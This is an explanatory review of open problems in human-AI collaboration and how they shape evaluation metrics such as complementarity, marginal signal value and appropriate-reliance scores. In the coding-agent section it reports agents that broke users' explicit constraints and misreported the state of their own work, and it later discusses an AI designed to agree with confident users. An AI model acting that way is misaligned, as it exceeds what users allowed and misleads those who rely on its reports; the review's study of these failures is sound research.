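# Open problems in human-AI collaboration and how they shape evaluation metrics

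## What human-AI collaboration is and what remains unsolved

Human-AI collaboration is work that one or more people and one or more artificial intelligence (AI) systems do together on the same task. It can be as limited as a doctor glancing at a program's reading of a scan, or as close as a programmer and a coding assistant editing the same files all afternoon. Researchers often call the people and AI systems involved a human-AI team. In its plainest sense, this term leaves open whether the AI is a true team member or just a very capable tool.

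*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces the idea of human-AI collaboration to J.C.R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart. In 1960, Licklider imagined a computer that people would think with as they think with a colleague. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using machines, methods and training to improve people's own ability to solve problems. Licklider expected people to set the goals and judge the results while the computer did the routine work of preparing for decisions. Computers now do much more than routine work, but the hope is still that a person and a computer together will do better than either alone.

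Nobody can yet design a human-AI team that reliably outperforms people or AI working alone. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report on AI in military command, argues that teams will do this only if people can understand and predict the AI's behaviour, develop appropriate trust in it, make accurate decisions based on its output, and control it in time. Each of these is still an open research problem.

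### Four arrangements

Part of the difficulty is that the term "human-AI team" covers very different kinds of work. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers on such teams and found five types. In one study, a person and an AI used facial recognition to decide who could enter a restricted building. In another, two people and an AI took reconnaissance photographs from the air. A finding from the first study may not hold in the second.

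Researchers have not agreed on a list of the ways people and AI work together. Fragiadakis, Diou and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, distinguish three arrangements, according to whether the human leads, the AI leads or the two share the lead. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, distinguishes four, according to how independently the AI works and how often it takes the initiative. For measurement, it helps to classify arrangements by who acts and when the person can look at the work. This gives four arrangements that cover most of what people do.

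The most familiar form of human-AI collaboration is advice, where the AI recommends and a person decides. For example, someone might describe a rash to a chatbot and then decide whether to see a doctor. Fragiadakis and colleagues describe a professional example, in which an AI analyses medical images and a radiologist incorporates the analysis into a final diagnosis. A bad recommendation does harm only if the person accepts it, because nothing happens until they act.

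Delegation means handing the AI a whole task or subtask instead of asking its advice. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, describe a morning when an AI system has already rebooked a cheaper flight to a family wedding and spotted a forgotten streaming subscription, and the user approves both with a tap. The system has planned and carried out the steps, making most of the choices before the user sees an outcome. Weiss warns that delegation brings a loss of oversight and advises people to review at least a sample of what comes back. The 289 American adults surveyed by Wheeler and colleagues were more willing to delegate travel and communication than health or professional work. Many were happy for the AI to do most of a task as long as they kept the final say.

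In co-editing, the person and the AI both change the same piece of work. For example, a couple planning a holiday might write a budget in a shared document. The AI adds hotels, the couple removes one, and the AI rearranges the days around the gap. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) analysed similar travel-planning sessions, in which the AI could search databases and edit the shared text. When an AI only gives advice, an evaluator can compare the person's first answer with the AI's. In co-editing, there may be no separate answers to compare because both have revised the same document several times.

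People have come to work with AI agents by supervising them. An AI agent is a system that works through a task in many steps, chooses its own tools and acts directly on its surroundings, for instance by changing files or making bookings. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of such products, similarly includes only systems that can do the majority of tasks independently, even if they still need a person for critical decisions, and that can in practice choose tools and write to a computer. In a typical case, a developer asks a coding agent to add a delete function to a web dashboard, then monitors it while it reads the code, runs commands and edits files.

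Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers do this sort of work and identified seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing things by hand, and updating assets, their term for turning recurring guidance into something reusable. They started from Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, which grew out of autopilots and industrial robots. Those machines largely executed goals or instructions that a human had specified, whereas a coding agent works out its own way to the goal, so the supervisor has to check its method as well as the result. Supervision therefore starts with delegation, but the person stays with the work and can step in while it is under way.

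### The unsolved problems

People often cannot tell when the AI is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with a language model that always argued for the correct answer with some of them and never did with others. Participants who learned the right answer after each conversation came to follow the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time and the model that was always right 38%, which the researchers count as equally persuasive. The questions were deliberately hard, and people in a trial run got only 47% right, which is about chance, so participants had little knowledge to test the advice against. This made the test severe, but people who ask an AI about something they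 do not know are in the same position.

General wariness does not solve this, because knowing that some answers are wrong does not show which ones are. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, and 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they check its output at least some of the time.

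Discussions of this problem often conflate trust and reliance. Trust is a person's attitude towards the AI, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is whether the person accepts, changes or rejects the AI's output. Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* that trust largely determines reliance, but other factors also affect it. For example, a clerk rushing to finish her files may accept suggestions from a system she thinks poorly of. Over-reliance means accepting the AI's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe behaviour, and applying either requires knowing the correct answer. The remedy is usually called trust calibration, which means matching a person's trust to how reliable the AI is. Calibrating trust would not guarantee good decisions, because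 people do not always rely on an AI as much or as little as they trust it.

A second difficulty is that the human and the AI lack a compatible understanding of the work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly pushed back. The agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38% of these episodes, misread the request in 27%, and misreported the state of its own work in 23% (an episode could fall into more than one category). A misreading might be building a page that scrolls forever when the developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages. In 44% of the misreadings, the developer had left something important out of the instructions, so the agent was not solely at fault. The count excludes developers who fixed the code without complaining.

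Better models alone may not fix this. According to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), which draws on industry reports and developer surveys, the work of communicating with the agent, checking its output and steering it often holds users back more than incorrect code does.

There is also no known general rule for dividing work between people and AI. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for running mixed teams, points out that what a team can safely hand over depends on the AI system, the risk in the task and whether a qualified reviewer is free. Some teams hand over too little to make good use of the AI, while others hand over so much that they pass on work no one has reviewed. Teams don't notice either mistake until it has consequences. Imai and colleagues cite an experiment in which consultants who used AI on tasks outside its capabilities did worse than consultants without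 it. A rule against using AI for those tasks would need revising with the next model, because its capabilities would be different.

Finally, using AI may erode the skills people need to work with it. The patterns that Weiss describes, like most schemes for human oversight, assume a user who is expert enough to judge the AI's output. The best-known field evidence on this problem comes from colonoscopy. After clinics introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors' rate of finding a type of precancerous growth in procedures done without the AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists reasons for caution: the study covered only nineteen doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of the doctors' work did not significantly decline. Experiments in mathematics, reading and programming raise the same concern, but *Epistemic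 Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) is right that they do not by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill.

### Four choices inside every metric

Researchers disagree about which of these problems is central, and this affects how they evaluate human-AI teams. Anyone who designs a metric for such a team makes four choices, often without stating them.

One open problem is what to measure. The quality of the result is an obvious measure, but it leaves out the effort involved. Among the travel plans that Imai and colleagues placed in the top quality group, the effort of the interaction ranged from 854 to 60,324 tokens, a seventyfold difference. (Tokens are the word fragments in which language models handle text; the researchers counted the AI's at half weight because reading is quicker than writing.) A quality score treats the two extremes as equally successful, although the user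 who had to write and read through the longer session would probably consider it less successful.

Another is the baseline, the performance with which the evaluator compares the team's result. It might be the person alone, the AI alone, or another team that works differently. A team may do well only because its AI is strong, so *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) separates a system's performance from the contribution of how its members work together. Measuring what collaboration adds requires results for people alone and for AI alone. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) sketches a study on real software problems that would compare both with two kinds of team.

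Most metrics cover the immediate task and not what happens to human ability over months of use, a gap that *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) sets out to fill. Even fifteen minutes can be enough to reverse a result. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems, half of them with an AI assistant in a sidebar and half without. The assisted group did better while it had help, so an evaluation that stopped there would have reported a gain. But after the researchers removed the assistant without warning, that group solved 71% of the last three problems, against 77% for the group that never had it.

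The last choice is whether to score a case, a person or a team. Scoring cases shows which decisions the advice helped with. Scoring people shows who benefited, which an average can hide. In the same experiment by Liu and colleagues, participants who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers later solved 65% of the final problems alone, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had no AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the gap may reflect existing differences between them as much as the way they used it. Scoring the team treats the whole session as one performance, including the effort the partners spent understanding each other.

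An evaluator's diagnosis of the problem largely determines all four choices: what to measure, what to compare it with, over what period, and what unit to score. An evaluator who thinks the problem is misplaced trust will count accepted and rejected recommendations, compare each with the correct answer, and score case by case within one sitting. One who worries about lost skill will test people without the AI, preferably months later, and compare each person's results with their own earlier ones or with those of people who never had the help. If the problem is a missing shared understanding, the evaluator will count misunderstandings and repairs over a whole session and score the pair. If it is a poor division of work, the natural comparison is between the same team's results under two different splits of the tasks. An evaluator who picks a ready-made metric also adopts the diagnosis behind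 it, whether or not that diagnosis fits the collaboration being evaluated.

### An invented example

The following figures are made up, and kept simple so that different metrics can work on the same data. A person and an AI each judge the same 1,000 cases, and every case has a yes-or-no answer. The person alone gets 700 right. The AI alone gets 800 right. Their successes overlap only in part:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
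|---|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| **Person wrong** | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| **Total** | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Now the person judges the cases with the AI's advice, and gets 780 right.

With only two possible answers, the partners agree in the 700 cases where both are right or both are wrong. They disagree in the other 300, where the AI is right twice as often as the person. If the person never abandons an answer the AI shares, 600 of the 780 correct answers come from cases where both were already right, and the other 180 come from disagreements.

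The total does not show how the person arrived at those 180 correct answers. One person might keep their own correct answer in all 100 cases where the AI was wrong, but take its good advice in only 80 of the other 200. In the disagreements, this person under-relies on the AI 120 times and never over-relies on it. Another might give way in all 100 cases and take the good advice in 180 of the 200, over-relying 100 times and under-relying 20 times. Both people get 780 answers right overall. In the 100 cases where the person and the AI both start out wrong, either person ends up accepting a wrong answer from the AI. By definition this is also over-reliance, although the advice changed nothing.

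So 780 is 80 more than the person managed alone and 20 fewer than the AI did, and different metrics judge it differently.

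## The view that a team should beat both of its members

On one view, the team in that example has failed, because it makes more mistakes than the AI would alone and also takes up a person's working day. People who hold this view ask for complementarity, also called synergy, which means that the team does better than either the person or the AI alone. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "essential property" of a human-AI team.

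The argument rests on cost. If the AI alone would get 80% of cases right, a team that also gets 80% has paid for a person's attention on every case without getting any more correct answers. If the person is the better partner and the team only matches them, the employer has bought and maintained software that adds no correct answers. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used this reasoning against earlier research on AI systems that explain their suggestions. Those studies had found that explanations made teams more accurate, but only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the best team, so anyone who cared only about accuracy would have done better to use the AI alone.

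A weaker standard, augmentation, requires only that the team do better than the person alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes the two standards in discussing AI in research. The distinction matters because, across 106 experiments, teams on average beat the unaided person but lost to the better of their two members. A report that a tool "improves performance" may therefore be true even if the team does not beat both of its members.

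### Scoring the example

Let H, A and T be the shares of cases that the person alone, the AI alone and the team get right. The definitions are then short:

- Augmentation: T > H
- Complementarity: T > max(H, A)
- Ceiling: C = 1 − (the share of cases in which both partners are wrong)

The ceiling (C) is the score of an ideal selector that picks the right answer whenever either partner has it. In the invented example, the person (H) scores 0.70, the AI (A) 0.80 and the team (T) 0.78. Both partners are wrong in 100 of the 1,000 cases, so C is 0.90. The team scores 8 points above the person, 2 below the AI and 12 below the ceiling.

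The room for complementarity is the gap between the better partner's score and the ceiling. Here it is 10 points, from the 100 cases that only the person gets right. Some teams have much less room. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) found that teams beat both members by only about 3 to 4%, and attributes the small gain to how few cases only one partner could handle.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out what a team has to do to use that room. Suppose again that the person never abandons an answer that the AI shares. The team's answers then differ from the AI's only where the person overrules it, so

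T − A = (share of cases where the person rightly overrules the AI) − (share where they wrongly overrule it).

For the two people in the example, the differences are 100 − 120 and 0 − 20, so each ends up 20 cases behind the AI. The team's gain over the person alone is likewise the share of cases where the person rightly defers to the AI minus the share where they wrongly defer. A team is complementary when both differences are positive. The strength of this account is that it is close to simple arithmetic, so it holds however the person makes decisions.

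Campagner and colleagues applied the idea to seven clinical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and then made a final decision. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI. The percentages below are calculated from the counts they published.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Team | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractures on spinal X-rays | 79 | 78 | 88 | 95 |
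| Colorectal lesions on video | 77 | 73 | 80 | 87 |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | 83 | 80 | 84 | 95 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78 | 81 | 80 | 90 |
| Knee lesions on MRI | 76 | 80 | 77 | 95 |
| Bleeding risk on colonoscopy | 73 | 83 | 78 | 93 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59 | 70 | 66 | 80 |

The first three teams achieved complementarity, and in all three the doctors outperformed the AI. The knee and colitis studies had the same ceiling, but only the colitis team beat both of its members, so a high ceiling does not explain complementarity.

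The doctors in the four failures corrected the AI often enough, but they took too little of its good advice. Campagner and colleagues instead attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. By their own counts, when the AI was wrong about a knee and the radiologist had been right, the radiologist kept the right answer in 202 of 223 cases. The losses came from the 284 cases in which the AI was right and the radiologist wrong, because the radiologist kept the wrong answer in 238 of them. The other three failures look similar.

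The X-ray study also shows that the ceiling is not a strict limit. In 10 of 288 readings, the doctor and the AI were both wrong at first, but the doctor's final answer was right. Even a wrong second opinion can make someone look again.

### What a second opinion is worth

The ideal selector chooses between partners with hindsight, but a real team needs information to work out which partner is right before anyone knows the answer. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) summarises work by Rastogi and colleagues, who advise designers to name the specific source of any gain they hope for. For instance, the partners might have different models of the world, or different information, as when a doctor who has looked after a patient for years knows things that are not in any database.

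Nalisnick and colleagues would like a team never to do worse than its best member. To ensure this, the team must know how the partners' evidence is related as well as how reliable each partner is. Suppose both partners give calibrated confidence scores, so that 70% of the answers they call 70% certain are right. A theorem by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, which Nalisnick and colleagues cite, shows that any fixed rule for combining such scores will in some situations do worse than the worse partner, unless the rule always follows the same partner.

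The standard measure of a signal's value in decision theory is the improvement in the expected result when someone uses the signal as well as possible, compared with deciding without it. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an umbrella. Getting caught in the rain without one loses 100 points, carrying one on a dry day loses 50, and the other two outcomes lose nothing. If the chance of rain is 30% and there is no forecast, the best plan is to leave the umbrella at home, with an expected loss of 30 points. Following a forecast that is right 80% of the time, on wet and dry days alike, reduces the expected loss to 13 points, so the forecast is worth 17 points.

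To someone who has already heard that forecast on the radio, reading it again in the newspaper is worth nothing. This is why an AI's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness as an adviser. What counts is the marginal value of its signal, which is the value of the person's and the AI's information together minus the value of the person's information alone. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, write this as

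v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H),

where A and H now stand for the AI's signal and the person's information.

The marginal value of the AI's signal can also exceed its value alone. The paper's example is a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI, working from separate evidence, each detect 70% of true cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one signal is available and it is positive, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease, probably too low to justify treatment. If both the doctor and the AI flag the patient, the chance is 83.1%. The two signals together would therefore change the treatment decision, although neither would alone.

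People do not use signals perfectly. For a broad class of scoring rules, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues prove that a person's gain from AI help equals the marginal value of the AI's signal minus a penalty for using it badly. When the penalty exceeds that value, the advice makes the person perform worse. An evaluator who finds no gain should ask whether the AI's signal contained nothing new or the person misused it, since the remedies differ.

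### A model of shared evidence

The same six researchers turned this split into a model that predicts when a team will beat both of its members. The February version covers people estimating a quantity. The November version, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), adapts the model to yes-or-no decisions and adds trust, and it suits the running example.

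It starts from cues, which are small pieces of evidence about the right answer. For a physics question, they might be the relevant law, a telling detail in an answer choice and a memory of a similar problem. The person and the AI each have some cues, and they may share a few. In the simplest case, all cues are equally informative, and a partner's capability is the number of their cues multiplied by how informative each one is. If the person's capability is *h* and the AI's is *a*, the person working alone is right with probability Φ(√(h/2)) and the AI with probability Φ(√(a/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

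Information overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Overlap can be high without anyone noticing. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that researchers and AI systems may reach correlated judgements because both rely on the same literature and datasets.

Each partner's cues add up to one number, which is positive if they favour yes and negative if they favour no, and further from zero the stronger they are. The person multiplies their own number by a weight *u* and the AI's by a weight *w*, adds the two and answers according to the sign. The team is then right with probability Φ(r), where

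r = (uh + wa) / √(2(u²h + w²a + 2λuwa)).

The last term under the root is the price of overlap. A shared cue enters the sum twice, so a misleading one does double damage. The weights that make the team as accurate as possible are

u = (h − λa) / (h − λ²a) and w = h(1 − λ) / (h − λ²a).

People can get these weights wrong in two ways. The first is to misjudge the overlap. Someone unaware of it sets both weights to 1 and treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation, an error economists call correlation neglect. The second involves trust, which in this model is a number that multiplies the AI's weight. At 1 the person takes the AI's evidence at face value, and below 1 they discount it. Trust in this sense measures reliance more than the attitude that questionnaires record.

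The person who is right 70% of the time and the AI that is right 80% of the time have capabilities of about 0.55 and 1.42. With no overlap, the best weights are both 1, r is 0.99, and the team gets 83.9% right. The team therefore achieves complementarity, beating the AI alone by almost 4 points.

With an overlap of 0.3, the team gets 80.3% at best. The AI has about 2.6 times as many cues as the person, so the shared 30% of its cues amounts to 77% of the person's. If the person has 10 cues, the AI has about 26 and they share roughly 8, which leaves the person with about two that the AI lacks. The best weights are therefore 0.30 for the person's own evidence and 0.91 for the AI's. A person who overlooks the overlap and weights both at 1 gets 79.6%, slightly worse than the AI alone.

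Here the overlap lowers the team's score by 3.6 points, and double counting lowers it by another 0.7. Teaching people about correlation neglect would recover only the 0.7 points. If the partners compared their cues one by one and counted each only once, the team would recover slightly more, reaching 81.0% by the same arithmetic. This is a small argument for an AI that gives its reasons as well as its verdict.

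In the model, an overlap of about 0.23 would produce the 100 cases in the invented table where both partners are wrong. The best possible weighting of the two signals would then get about 81% of cases right. The team got 78%, which was 12 points below the ceiling but only about 3 points below what it could have achieved by weighing the signals better. Closing the other 9 points or so would have required hindsight. Guo and colleagues argue more generally that evaluators should compare a team with the best result possible on the information it had at the time.

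### Where the team wins and where it loses

Kong and colleagues consider a person who ignores overlap, and divide all combinations of AI capability and overlap into regions according to who does best. The team does best in the complementarity region, and the AI alone does best in the automation region. In the impairment region, the person alone does best, so the AI's advice does harm.

An AI makes a person less accurate only if it is weak and mostly repeats what the person knows. If the person takes the AI's evidence at face value, the overlap has to be above one half. For example, suppose an AI is right 62% of the time and shares 90% of its cues with our person, who is right 70% of the time alone. Working with that AI would lower the person's accuracy slightly, to 69.3%.

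Automation is the more common danger as AI improves. At an overlap of 0.3, the AI alone does better than this person's team once it is right about 79% of the time, so the 80% AI narrowly beats the team. If the person keeps ignoring the overlap, a sufficiently capable AI will do better alone, however small the overlap is. A person who used the best weights would never do worse than the AI alone, because extra evidence cannot hurt someone who weighs it correctly. At worst they would tie, when the AI already had all of their cues.

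A larger AI does not necessarily overlap less with the person. If it draws more cues at random from the same pool, the expected overlap still equals the share of the pool that the person already has. The researchers therefore recommend training AI to predict what people miss. An experiment by Guo and colleagues supports this recommendation, as people improved more over their unaided performance when the AI's predictions contained more information that their own judgements lacked.

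In the model, distrusting the AI helps a person who double-counts shared evidence if the AI is weak and repetitive, but it also lowers the capability at which the AI alone beats the team. At an overlap of one half, that threshold is 1.62 times the person's capability if they take the AI's evidence at face value, and 1.41 times if they give it half that weight. Taking the evidence at face value can also give it too little weight. In the worked case with an overlap of 0.3, a person unaware of the overlap should weight the AI's evidence about three times as heavily as their own, because it already contains most of what they know.

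Kong and colleagues estimated the model on ChatBench, a dataset of people answering test questions with and without a chatbot. In the 2,199 pairs of answers they used, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with AI help. People gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.285, where 1 is ideal. Those paired with GPT-4o got 85.1% right, while GPT-4o alone got 88.4%, which puts that team in the automation region. Those paired with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b got 79.5%, while Llama alone got 78.7%, a difference too small to show which did better. Both chatbots date from 2024. The estimated model implies that a stronger AI would move the team further into automation unless people learned to use it better.

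There are two reasons to read "a quarter of the ideal" with care. First, the researchers measured the strength of the AI's evidence by asking each chatbot the same question up to 50 times and counting how often it was right. Participants saw only one conversation, so the ideal user had information that they lacked. Second, when the researchers simulated a person who weighed the same two signals well, accuracy rose by 2.6 points with GPT-4o but fell by 1.4 points with Llama. Real users could read the weaker model's reasoning and reject it when it looked wrong, which a single number for the strength of its evidence cannot capture.

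The data also give little support to double counting, the mechanism at the centre of the model. Estimated overlap was low, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. The researchers could rule out that people neglected the overlap completely, but could not tell how aware of it they were. Overlap was about 0.20 in mathematics, where people and AI would be expected to use the same methods, and close to zero in moral reasoning. On these questions the main loss came from ignoring good advice, though double counting may matter more among experts, who share more of their evidence with the AI.

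### Being right and being believed

An AI trained on what people miss may get worse where they are strong, which is where they can catch its mistakes. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) argue in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* that this can lead people to stop listening to the AI. They cite experiments in which people's trust depended heavily on whether the AI agreed with them when they felt confident.

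In this simple model of the user, people keep their own answer when they feel confident. When they feel unsure, they follow the AI with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them when they are confident. For example, if the AI contradicts them in 30% of the cases where they feel confident, they follow it 70% of the time when they feel unsure.

An AI that is less accurate on the cases a person feels unsure about can still make a better team if the person follows it more often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person is right in 55% of their unsure cases. One AI is right in 85% of those cases but contradicts the person in 30% of the cases they feel confident about. The person follows it 70% of the time, which brings their accuracy on the unsure cases to 76%. A second AI is right in only 80% of the unsure cases but contradicts the person in just 10% of the confident ones. The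 person follows it 90% of the time and reaches 77.5%.

The complementarity-alignment trade-off is between correcting the user's mistakes and agreeing with the user's judgement, which is all "alignment" means here. Amin, Yin and Khanna prove, for a common type of classifier, that one model generally cannot be best at both. As the model approaches the point of greatest agreement, each further gain in agreement can bring a larger loss of useful correction. They propose training one model to agree with people where they are confident and another to be accurate where they are not, with a routing rule to select which model's advice to show. On an image benchmark built from real people's accuracy and confidence, this approach raised team accuracy by up to 9% over a standard AI and up to 6% over a single model trained for the team.

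Under this proposal, the AI never corrects confident mistakes, which may be the most dangerous ones. If a doctor were certain of a wrong diagnosis, the AI would agree. In the model, this agreement does no harm because a confident person would have ignored the AI anyway. The gains also depend on people continuing to trust an adviser designed to agree with them, and they might stop if they found out.

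### The objection that it is all or nothing

The usual formal definition of complementarity gives a team a score of 1 if its error is lower than each member's and 0 otherwise. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) criticize using this definition as the gold standard, but they want to keep the concept.

They object in part that the score leaves out too much. Two partners who both perform badly pass if they do slightly better together. No team can beat a perfect AI, so a person who simply followed one would fail the test despite making excellent decisions. A team can also pass on average while failing a particular group of patients. And because calculating the score requires the right answers, it cannot help a doctor who must decide whether to believe the AI before the right answer is known.

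Their other complaint is that the standard definition ignores the size of the gain and the time and work it takes. They describe a forensic examiner, Clarice, who compares recordings of robbery calls with suspects' voices. She and her software usually agree, and together they do slightly better than either alone. But each extra round of comparison takes up her scarce time, and she has to document it well enough to survive cross-examination. This extra work postpones hearings and adds to the laboratory's backlog. The collaboration is a success by the standard definition, but the laboratory would be sensible not to pursue it in most cases.

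Ferrario and colleagues answer this complaint with a measure of net gain. They subtract the team's error from the error of its better member, then subtract the cost of working together, converted into units of error at a rate the institution chooses. Suppose the person in the running example improved and got 820 cases right, 20 more than the AI. If they spent a minute on each of the 1,000 cases, every extra correct answer would take 50 minutes of work. A cancer clinic might well accept that, while a company sorting holiday photographs would not. Because the rate can determine whether the net gain is positive, Ferrario and colleagues ask evaluators to state and justify it.

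The paper's wider defence draws on reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. A patient who receives a diagnosis cannot check it, but can ask whether this doctor, using this system in this way, has a good record. A history of beating both members is evidence that the process is reliable, as are proper validation, staff training and monitoring after each software update. On this account, complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good team, and the paper advises regulators not to require it.

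This keeps the concept but drops the claim that a team must beat both of its members to be worth having. It also fails to account for the resources that other teams use or save, because net gain is defined only for teams that beat both members. If a doctor working with an AI makes the same diagnoses in half the time, accuracy has not improved, so the measure leaves out the time saved.

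## The view that people should rely on AI only when it is right

A human-AI team's accuracy does not show whether the person used the AI's advice sensibly. Many researchers therefore judge the person's choices one by one. They want people to accept the AI's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which they call appropriate reliance. They see misplaced trust as the central problem of human-AI collaboration.

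### From autopilots to AI advice

This view grew out of research on automation in aircraft, ships and factories. Much of its vocabulary comes from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, so that people stop monitoring it properly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting it, often because of false alarms. Suppose a fault occurs on one day in 1,000, and an alarm always detects it but also goes off on one in 100 days without a fault. About ten of every eleven alarms are then false, and workers who notice this may start ignoring them. *Abuse* is a failure by designers and managers, who automate a job without considering how well people can do what remains of it.

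Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, explained misuse and disuse largely through trust. One of their examples of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In an example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Researchers still use Lee and See's distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour.

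They describe well-placed trust in terms of three properties, which a traveller with a translation app can illustrate:

- **Calibration** is good if, for example, the app is right nine times in ten and the traveller expects about that.
- **Resolution** is how much trust changes when capability changes. If one app is right 95% of the time and another 60%, a traveller who trusts them almost equally has poor resolution.
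- **Specificity** is how closely trust follows particular functions and moments. The traveller might trust the app with menus but not with contracts (functional specificity), and trust it less in a noisy station than in a quiet hotel (temporal specificity).

Calibration alone does not achieve much. Someone who knows only that the AI in the running example is right 80% of the time, and that they themselves are right 70% of the time, can do no better than always follow it, which gets 800 cases right. To do better, they have to know something about which cases it gets wrong. The National Academies report notes that calibrating trust has not been enough to produce superior performance, and that calibration makes no difference when the person and the machine do well and badly on the same cases. It adds that relying on a machine that is worse than the person can make sense if it frees the person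 for something more important.

In an experiment that Lee and See cite, warier people detected fewer of an automated system's failures. Those who scored low on a questionnaire about complacency detected 19% of the failures, compared with 53% for those who scored high.

### Counting good and bad switches

Researchers have often measured appropriate reliance by counting how much right advice people accept and how much wrong advice they reject. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that a person who accepts right advice may simply have had the same answer already. They therefore ask people to answer alone, then show them the AI's answer and let them revise their own. They ignore every case in which the person's first answer matches the AI's, and calculate two shares from the rest:

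- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

The running example has 200 cases of the first type and 100 of the second. Suppose a new person takes the AI's good advice in 120 of the 200 and keeps their own right answer in 60 of the 100. Both measures are then 60%. Together with the 600 cases that both partners got right, that again makes 780 correct answers. The table compares this person with the two from before.

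| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stubborn person** | 40% (80 of 200) | 100% (100 of 100) | 780 |
| **Middling person** | 60% (120 of 200) | 60% (60 of 100) | 780 |
| **Deferential person** | 90% (180 of 200) | 0% (0 of 100) | 780 |

The two measures are useful because they distinguish people who are equally accurate but probably need different help. Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to score 100% on both, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could detect. They call reliance appropriate if the person and the AI perform better together than either does alone, so none of the three people here relies on the AI appropriately. Someone with equal scores on the two measures would need more than two thirds on each to meet this standard.

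Either measure is easy to misread on its own. Someone who ignored the cases and switched to the AI's answer at random in 30% of disagreements would, on average, score 30% on relative AI reliance and 70% on relative self-reliance. The two scores add up to about 100% however often such a person switches, so a total above 100% is a sign that someone can tell good advice from bad. The stubborn person's total is 140%, the middling person's is 120%, and the deferential person's is 90%, which is slightly worse than chance.

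This matters for an experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. Half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. Without highlights, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. The researchers concluded from the high self-reliance that participants could largely recognise wrong advice. But the scores add up to just over 101%, because participants switched in 30% of disagreements when the AI was right and in 28% when it was wrong. They were reluctant to switch, but showed almost no ability to tell right advice from wrong. With highlights, the scores were 38.9% and 69.5%, which suggests slightly better discrimination, although the rise in AI reliance was only borderline statistically significant.

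Even perfect scores on these measures would not guarantee a good team. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let both of them tell when to believe it. Both use the advice perfectly, yet Avery's team gets 82% right and Blake's 55%. The measures cover only how people handle advice, and the gap between these teams comes mostly from how accurate Avery and Blake are on their own.

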